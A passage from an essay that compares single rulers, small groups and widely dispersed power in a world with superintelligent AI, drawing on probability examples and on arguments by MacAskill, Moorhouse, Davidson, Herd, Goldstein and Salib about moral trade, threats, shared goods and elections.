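Suppose anyone who might gain absolute power has a 5% chance of being malevolent. If five such people decide everything by majority vote, and their characters are independent, the chance that at least three are malevolent is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.1%. Moving from one ruler to five therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about 40.

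But the members of a real junta would probably have come to power through the same struggle, so their characters would not be independent. Suppose one group in ten forms through a struggle so brutal that each survivor has a 50% chance of being malevolent, and the other nine groups contain nobody malevolent. Any given member still has a 5% chance of being malevolent. But a group of five from the brutal struggle has a malevolent majority half the time, so the overall risk of a malevolent majority is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, the same as the risk that a single ruler is malevolent.

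The risk is also 5% if four members always defer to the fifth, because only the leader's character matters. Purges can make a group more dangerous than a single ruler. There is a 23% chance that at least one of five independent members is malevolent, and if that member could always purge the others, the group would be more than four times as dangerous as one ruler. The group would have to stop such a member about four times out of five to be safer than one ruler.

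The Soviet leadership failed to stop one of its members from taking sole power. Seven men sat on the Politburo elected in 1924, and by the end of 1940 Stalin was the only one alive. He had four of the others shot, one of his agents murdered Trotsky, and Tomsky killed himself to avoid arrest.

Herd thinks a small, cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, especially if its AI were built so that no member could gain from a power struggle. The AI would have to refuse orders from any member acting alone, and the members would have to agree to this before one of them gained an advantage.

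In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, MacAskill applied similar reasoning to countries. He thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian while it develops superintelligence, but five democracies are unlikely to all do so. If each had an independent 20% chance, all five would become authoritarian only 0.03% of the time, although at least one would do so 67% of the time. MacAskill expects the other countries to guard against that when they all jointly write the AI's constitution, since each would want to forbid the AI from helping another country's leader seize power. However, the five risks would not be fully independent, because all these governments would stop needing their citizens' labour at about the same time.

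### The chance of including good values

Keeping out the worst people doesn't guarantee that anyone in the group has good values. Suppose 1% of people would reach the right moral view after reflection and act on it. A group of five would include at least one of them about 5% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵), a group of a hundred 63% of the time, and a group of a thousand almost always. If people who win power are only a tenth as likely as others to have this trait, a group of a thousand would include one 63% of the time.

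But one person with the right view may achieve very little in a large group. If 1% of people have the right view, there is a 1% chance that a single ruler, who holds all the power, has it. Among a thousand equal rulers, about ten have it, and together they hold 1% of the power. If value is proportional to the resources devoted to the right goal, the expected result in both cases is 1% of the value of the best feasible future. Sharing power improves on this only if people with good values can turn a small share of power into a larger share of what they want. If the group decides everything by majority vote, they might get nothing.

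### Moral trade

One way to do this is *moral trade*, an exchange between parties with different moral views that each party thinks makes the world better. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if only a narrow range of outcomes is good, this kind of trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly great future.

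In MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example, most people want a common-sense utopia and would be content with the Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the utilitarians have every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. They consider minorities as small as one person in a million, because a minority can do well if it wants things that others hardly value. They compare it to a rich collector who acquires most of the world's Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait, even though he owns only a tiny fraction of the world's wealth.

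Such trades require several conditions:

- The minority needs resources or rights that others can't simply take away. A majority could, for instance, ban something that only the minority values.
- Each side must be able to rely on the other to keep its word. Superintelligent AI might help by making contracts impossible to break.
- The two sides must want different things, or find something that satisfies both. People who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

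The last condition is hard to meet when both sides want as much as possible of the same resources. Two people who each want the whole universe to worship their own god have little to offer each other, even though their values look similar. Either might find it easier to trade with an environmentalist, who may want different resources.

This is a serious limit if the right moral view is linear. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a hundred is altruistic, about one in ten people with linear wants will be altruistic. People without linear wants might trade away the distant galaxies, leaving the altruists with perhaps 10% of them. This is ten times the altruists' original share, but far below the 50% that would make the future mostly great on a linear view.

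The timing of a bargain also matters. People who still lack ordinary comforts might happily trade their claim to distant galaxies for them. Once they are very rich, they may want the galaxies for themselves.

With a single ruler, most of these gains disappear. He might have no use for the other galaxies, but his subjects could only ask for them, because they would have nothing he needed in return.

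MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is usually a mistake for someone to seek power because he doubts that other people will come to share his values. In their example, a person with a billionth of the world's power increases it a hundredfold, but this raises the value of the future by only about a millionth of what total power would be worth to him. They think he could do more good by improving a future in which many people come to agree. But they make an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, and a person in a position to take over the world could do that.

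### Threats

People who can bargain can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat a vast number of animals unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. Bob would consider either outcome worse than a world without Alice, because if he gives in, he has less to spend on what he values, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, animals suffer that would otherwise have been left alone.

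Carrying out even a few threats could cancel the gains from trade. Suppose 99% of resources go to good uses and 1% to carrying out threats, but each unit of deliberately produced suffering counts a hundred times as much as a unit of good. The total is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

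One advantage of concentrated power is that a secure ruler has no rivals on Earth to threaten him. A law against threats might give a larger group the same protection, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that all sides would accept such a law or that it would last. They say they have not studied the problem in depth.

### Things that everyone values a little

A large group can also achieve things that none of its members would pay for alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, defines a *moral public good* as something many people want for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit personally, such as an end to factory farming.

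Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with either simulated copies of themselves or flourishing civilisations that everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of his own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, and doesn't value other people's copies at all. Acting alone, each person chooses copies. But if they all agree to create civilisations, the resulting million galaxies are worth a thousand times as much to each person as one galaxy of his own copies.

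Davidson and colleagues also give an example in which each person's satisfaction is √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*, where *x* is what he spends on basic goods for himself, *y* is what he spends on his copies, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good. An extra dollar of basic goods adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls below the 0.025 he gets from a dollar of copies once *x* passes $400. A single ruler therefore spends $400 on basic goods and everything else on copies. But if 10 billion people agree to contribute equally, each dollar per person raises $10 billion for the shared good, which adds 0.05 to each person's satisfaction, twice as much as a dollar of copies.

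| Who controls $100 trillion | Basic goods | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost everything | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

In this example, the agreement is worth making only if at least five billion people join. Davidson and colleagues think people may favor their own projects less strongly than the example assumes, so thousands or millions of participants could be enough. A junta of five would fund the shared good only if its members valued it at least a fifth as much as their copies.

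Everyone still has a reason to let others contribute to a shared good. One remedy is a contract that takes effect only if enough people sign, but a person who expects it to succeed without their signature does better by not signing. Davidson and colleagues modelled a contract that needs signatures from 90% of 100 million people. If each person values the shared good 0.1% as much as their own projects, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it 0.001% as much, the contract succeeds only 0.001% of the time, even though each signatory would get $900 worth of benefit for $1. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute.

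Davidson and colleagues therefore favour spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund things they vote for. They argue as much against millions of independent powers as against a dictator.

The outcome also depends on people's preferences. If selfish wants are quickly satisfied, a single ruler may spend more on shared goods than several would, because he has only one person's wants to satisfy first. If people devote a fixed share of their resources to others, regardless of what those resources can achieve, neither coordination nor the number of rulers makes any difference. American billionaires' giving looks more like fixed-share giving than like the preferences in the table, which is a good reason not to expect the table's dramatic shift to shared goods.

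People might also agree on something bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. Or they might cooperate in smaller groups. Someone who values his nation's good a hundred times as much as the world's would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people.

### Trading without contact

MacAskill has argued that a dictator who failed to reach good moral views would have nobody to trade with. Dai replied that this ignores *acausal trade*, in which agents who can't communicate or affect one another still cooperate because each expects the others to reason the same way.

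Davidson and colleagues describe one version of this. If the universe is large enough, it may contain huge numbers of agents who make decisions much as the ruler does. He can't influence them, but his choices are evidence about theirs. Spending a galaxy on something they all value suggests that they are doing the same, while spending it on copies of himself suggests that they are making copies of themselves, which are worthless to him. On a theory of choice that counts this kind of evidence, even a dictator who cared only slightly about the shared good could have reason to spend nearly everything on it. He couldn't rely on the others to contribute in his place, because deciding not to contribute would be evidence that they had decided the same.

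But he would have to accept a disputed theory of rational choice and believe that enough similar agents existed and shared some of his values. Davidson and colleagues disagree among themselves about how large the effect would be.

Dai's main concern is that competition could disrupt philosophical progress, partly because rival groups would use AI for persuasion. People might then never work out whether acausal trade makes sense, and could miss out on gains far larger than those from ordinary trade. A ruler who had no rivals and cared about getting the philosophy right would have time to do so.

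### Whether dispersed power would be stable

Herd's main argument for concentrating power is that the alternative could be fatal. If many people had AI that could invent weapons and build more powerful AI, the world would be safe only if defenders could stop every kind of attack, including kinds nobody had imagined. He compares such an AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. Whoever struck first might win, so the most vicious person could end up in charge. Preventing this would require watching every workshop and data centre, and whoever did the watching would have enormous power over everyone else.

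Cousin_it replies that defences would advance too. If someone created a virus in a basement, other people's AIs could find a cure, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. He also doubts that weapons that could destroy the world are getting easier to make, since building nuclear weapons still takes a powerful country. He accepts that someone might invent one that is easy to make, but thinks the danger from absolute rulers is much more certain.

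The defences would have to be extremely good. Suppose a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of launching an attack that could end civilisation, or about one attack a year in total. If defences stop 99.9% of attacks, civilisation has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. To raise that to 99%, they would have to stop 99.999%. So even if cousin_it is right that defences will keep improving, they may not improve fast enough.

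But power can be dispersed without giving everyone an AI that will build weapons. A commenter on the debate noted that AI companies already let most people use their systems while restricting dangerous requests. Everyone could use a powerful AI whose restrictions they set democratically. This would avoid much of Herd's objection, and he agrees that control by a small group would be much better if the group took direction from the public. It would be difficult, though, to stop the people running the machines from seizing control of them.

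A handful of rival rulers might be worse than either one ruler or many voters. Cousin_it expects rivals who spend resources on ordinary people to lose to those who don't. Suppose two equally large powers can each grow by 10% a year if they reinvest everything, but one spends enough on its people to reduce its growth to 9.5%. The other will be about 1.6 times as large after a century and about 95 times as large after a thousand years. Herd expects such competition to be fairly brief, because rivals can't go on spending everything on weapons they never use. An agreement, strong defences or a war could end it.

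### Markets and elections

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democratic government are the best institutions even for a future with superintelligent AI and settlements across space. They think writers on the long-term future worry too much about which outcome is best and too little about how institutions find better ones.

Their case for markets is partly about knowledge. A superintelligent planner could process far more information than Soviet planners could, but much of what people want becomes apparent only when they choose between real products at real prices, so the planner would still need something like a market. This is a strong argument against planning everyone's life in detail, but only if the ruler cares what people want.

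Goldstein and Salib also dispute MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that people with linear values have little to trade. One civilisation might specialise in spacecraft engines and another in computing, and exchanging what they learned could make both much richer. But this wouldn't settle who gets the galaxies. If two equal powers want every galaxy for incompatible purposes, each still gets only half of what it could achieve with all of them and the same technology.

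Their most relevant argument for democracy is that it corrects errors. Voters don't have to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell when things are going badly and can remove the government. Suppose 30% of new governments are bad, and voters remove bad ones after five years and good ones after ten. Bad governments then rule about 18% of the time. If a permanent ruler is equally likely to be bad, there is a 30% chance of bad government forever.

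Elections are less useful against mistakes that voters don't notice or that harm only beings without a vote. For example, they protect people from famine better than they protect digital minds from being owned. But if digital minds could vote, someone who could afford enough computers could create millions of voters who agreed with him. Rule by such an electorate might differ little from rule by one person. Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting AI systems' total share of the vote, or giving no vote to AI systems that simply carry out a person's wishes.

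They also consider well-meaning people who want to seize power to bring about a better future. Suppose the plan has a 20% chance of achieving half of all possible value and otherwise achieves nothing, while liberal institutions are certain to achieve 45%. The plan is worth only 10% on average, so liberal institutions are much better even though they have no chance of reaching 50%. These figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that a failed attempt produces something worse than nothing. But no one knows whether liberal institutions would achieve anything close to 45%, and on linear views they might achieve far less.

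Goldstein and Salib are also wary of the *long reflection*, Ord and MacAskill's proposal that humanity make itself safe and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what is good before doing anything irreversible. They argue that holding society still for that long would mean suppressing growth, and perhaps banning space settlement and AI development. At 3% annual growth, the economy would otherwise be more than 350 times larger after 200 years. If the long reflection only means continuing to debate and revise our values, liberal societies are already doing it. An AI could do centuries of thinking in an hour, but people would then either have to obey its conclusions or remain free to reject them.

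A narrower pause, such as a ban on settling other galaxies, could avoid some of these problems. It would not limit growth on Earth, and a delay of a few centuries would put only a tiny fraction of the galaxies out of reach. But someone would have to enforce the ban against everyone throughout, and anyone strong enough to do so might be very hard to remove.
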